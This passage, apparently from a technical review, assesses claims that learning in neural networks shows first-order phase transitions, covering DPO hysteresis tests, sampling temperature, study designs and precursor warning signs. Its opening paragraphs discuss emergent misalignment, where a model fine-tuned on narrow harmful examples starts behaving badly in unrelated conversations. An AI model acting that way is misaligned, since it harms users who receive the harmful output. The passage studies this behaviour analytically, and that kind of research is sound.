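In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises evidence that this change happens within a narrow window of training steps. It reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) developed order parameters for the change and found that behaviour shifts well after the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) has peaked. It also describes a 2025 experiment that found such a window in several model families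 and sizes using rank-1 LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains only two vectors, whose product is added to a weight matrix.

A product of two vectors resembles the linear chain with two weights, which reproduces the lag without having coexisting minima. If both weights start small and equal and there is no penalty, the gradient norm is proportional to (η − s)√s, where s is the learned strength and η its final value. The norm is largest at s = η/3, so any behaviour that needs more than a third of the final strength will appear after the peak, even though the loss falls throughout. Neither the narrow window nor the lag is evidence of a first-order transition. The share of harmful examples would be a better control parameter than the training step, because an experimenter can both raise and lower it.

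*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) comes closest to testing a language model for hysteresis. Its experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. DPO has a coefficient that is also written β but is unrelated to weight decay. In the derivation of DPO, β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, so a larger value should mean less change. Pollanen instead treats a larger β as more pressure to satisfy the preferences.

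Pollanen trained three models with 7 billion parameters each at 13 values of the coefficient between 0.0005 and 0.1. The order parameter was the margin, in log-probability, by which a model favoured the correct answers to three logic questions. In Mistral-7B, the margin was positive only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, which Pollanen describes as a sharp transition. The margin stayed negative in LLaMA-2-7B and changed smoothly in Qwen-1.5-7B.

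The evidence for sharpness in Mistral-7B is weak. At the five values from 0.008 to 0.015, the margins were +0.16, −0.06, +0.04, +0.15 and −0.04. The standard deviation between seeds at 0.006 was about 0.13, so the sign changes could be noise on a broad, smooth hump.

For the hysteresis test, Pollanen trained Mistral-7B with five seeds on two schedules. Training for 200 steps at 0.01 gave an average logic margin of +0.29. Training for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 gave an average of −0.12, and the margin was lower for all five seeds (p = 0.03). However, the second schedule was twice as long, so the experiment needs a third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 to separate the effect of the path from that of the extra training. Hysteresis in the theory's sense also requires both runs to have converged, which is doubtful after a few hundred steps.

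### Sampling temperature

Other reports, including several studies cited by Song and colleagues, concern phase transitions in the text that a trained model produces. One natural control parameter is the sampling temperature τ. A language model gives each possible next token a score z and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(z/τ). The weights stay fixed during sampling, so τ is unrelated to the temperature T of the theory, which makes the weights fluctuate. The probabilities are smooth functions of τ for τ > 0, so a true kink could appear only in the limit of infinitely long texts.

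At τ = 0, sampling is greedy: the model always picks the token with the highest score, so its output can jump when two smoothly changing scores cross. Hong and Hong describe their sampling from the small transformer both as greedy and as having a temperature of 1. If it was greedy, some of the abrupt changes in vocabulary could have come from such crossings.

### How far the designs could detect a first-order transition

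Few of these studies could have found coexisting solutions or hysteresis:

| Report | Varied | Runs per setting | Effect of starting point | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Model size, data mixture | 80 to 250 | Two groups of runs | Not tested |
| *Phase Transitions in Attention* | Number of training sequences | Several | None found with softmax | Not tested |
| Hong and Hong | Training step | 5 | No separate groups reported | Impossible |
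| Song and colleagues | Training step | 1 | Not tested | Impossible |
| Pollanen | DPO coefficient | Up to 5 | Too few runs to tell | One step down |

The training step can only increase, so hysteresis has no meaning when it is the control parameter. None of these studies tests whether the change sharpens as the system grows, which Bi and colleagues did test for grokking.

### Warning signs

*Phase Transitions in Attention* concludes that a first-order transition gives no precursor signal, so nobody could anticipate the new ability from observable quantities. In the zero-temperature theory, whether there is a precursor signal depends on where the jump happens and on whether the network loses or gains a feature.

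A learned minimum flattens as it approaches its limit of stability, whereas nothing special happens to it at the equal-loss point. The flattening could serve as a warning, because a network in a flatter minimum takes longer to recover from a small disturbance. For the chain of three weights with η = 0.8, the recovery time is 1 divided by the curvature for changes in the feature's size:

| β | Learned strength | Curvature | Recovery time |
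|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.687 | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| 0.200 | 0.557 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.295 (equal loss) | 0.400 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| 0.330 | 0.315 | 0.63 | 1.6 |
| 0.345 | 0.258 | 0.30 | 3.4 |
| 0.350 | 0.222 | 0.11 | 9.5 |

The recovery time changes smoothly through the equal-loss point and then grows without bound towards the limit of stability at 0.351. Noise of a given strength also causes larger fluctuations as the curvature falls. Both changes would therefore provide a warning before a network that follows the delay rule loses a feature. There would be less warning if noise carried the network over the barrier earlier.

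Before a network gains a feature, it sits at a minimum of the loss that lacks the feature. With three or more matrices, a stronger signal in the data doesn't reduce the curvature at that minimum, so there is no warning, whereas with two matrices the curvature falls to zero exactly where learning begins. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) propose a warning sign for second-order transitions like the two-matrix case. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* describes it as a form of heat capacity that detects the slowing down near the transition.

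The gradient peak that Arnold and Lörch found can come before a visible change in behaviour, but the model is already learning the new feature when the peak appears. Pollanen found that the variance between seeds was highest near the supposed boundary, at 0.006. Variance also peaks when runs divide evenly between two solutions, so it could help locate a boundary, but measuring it requires several full training runs at each setting.

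Sudden changes can sometimes be predicted without a precursor. Aoyama and colleagues give an equation for the time at which induction heads form, and the copy-head theory gives a formula for the number of training sequences at the jump. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to train many models of the same size, because some runs succeed at sizes where most still fail. If 5 per cent of runs succeed, training 60 gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, though this is practical only for small models.
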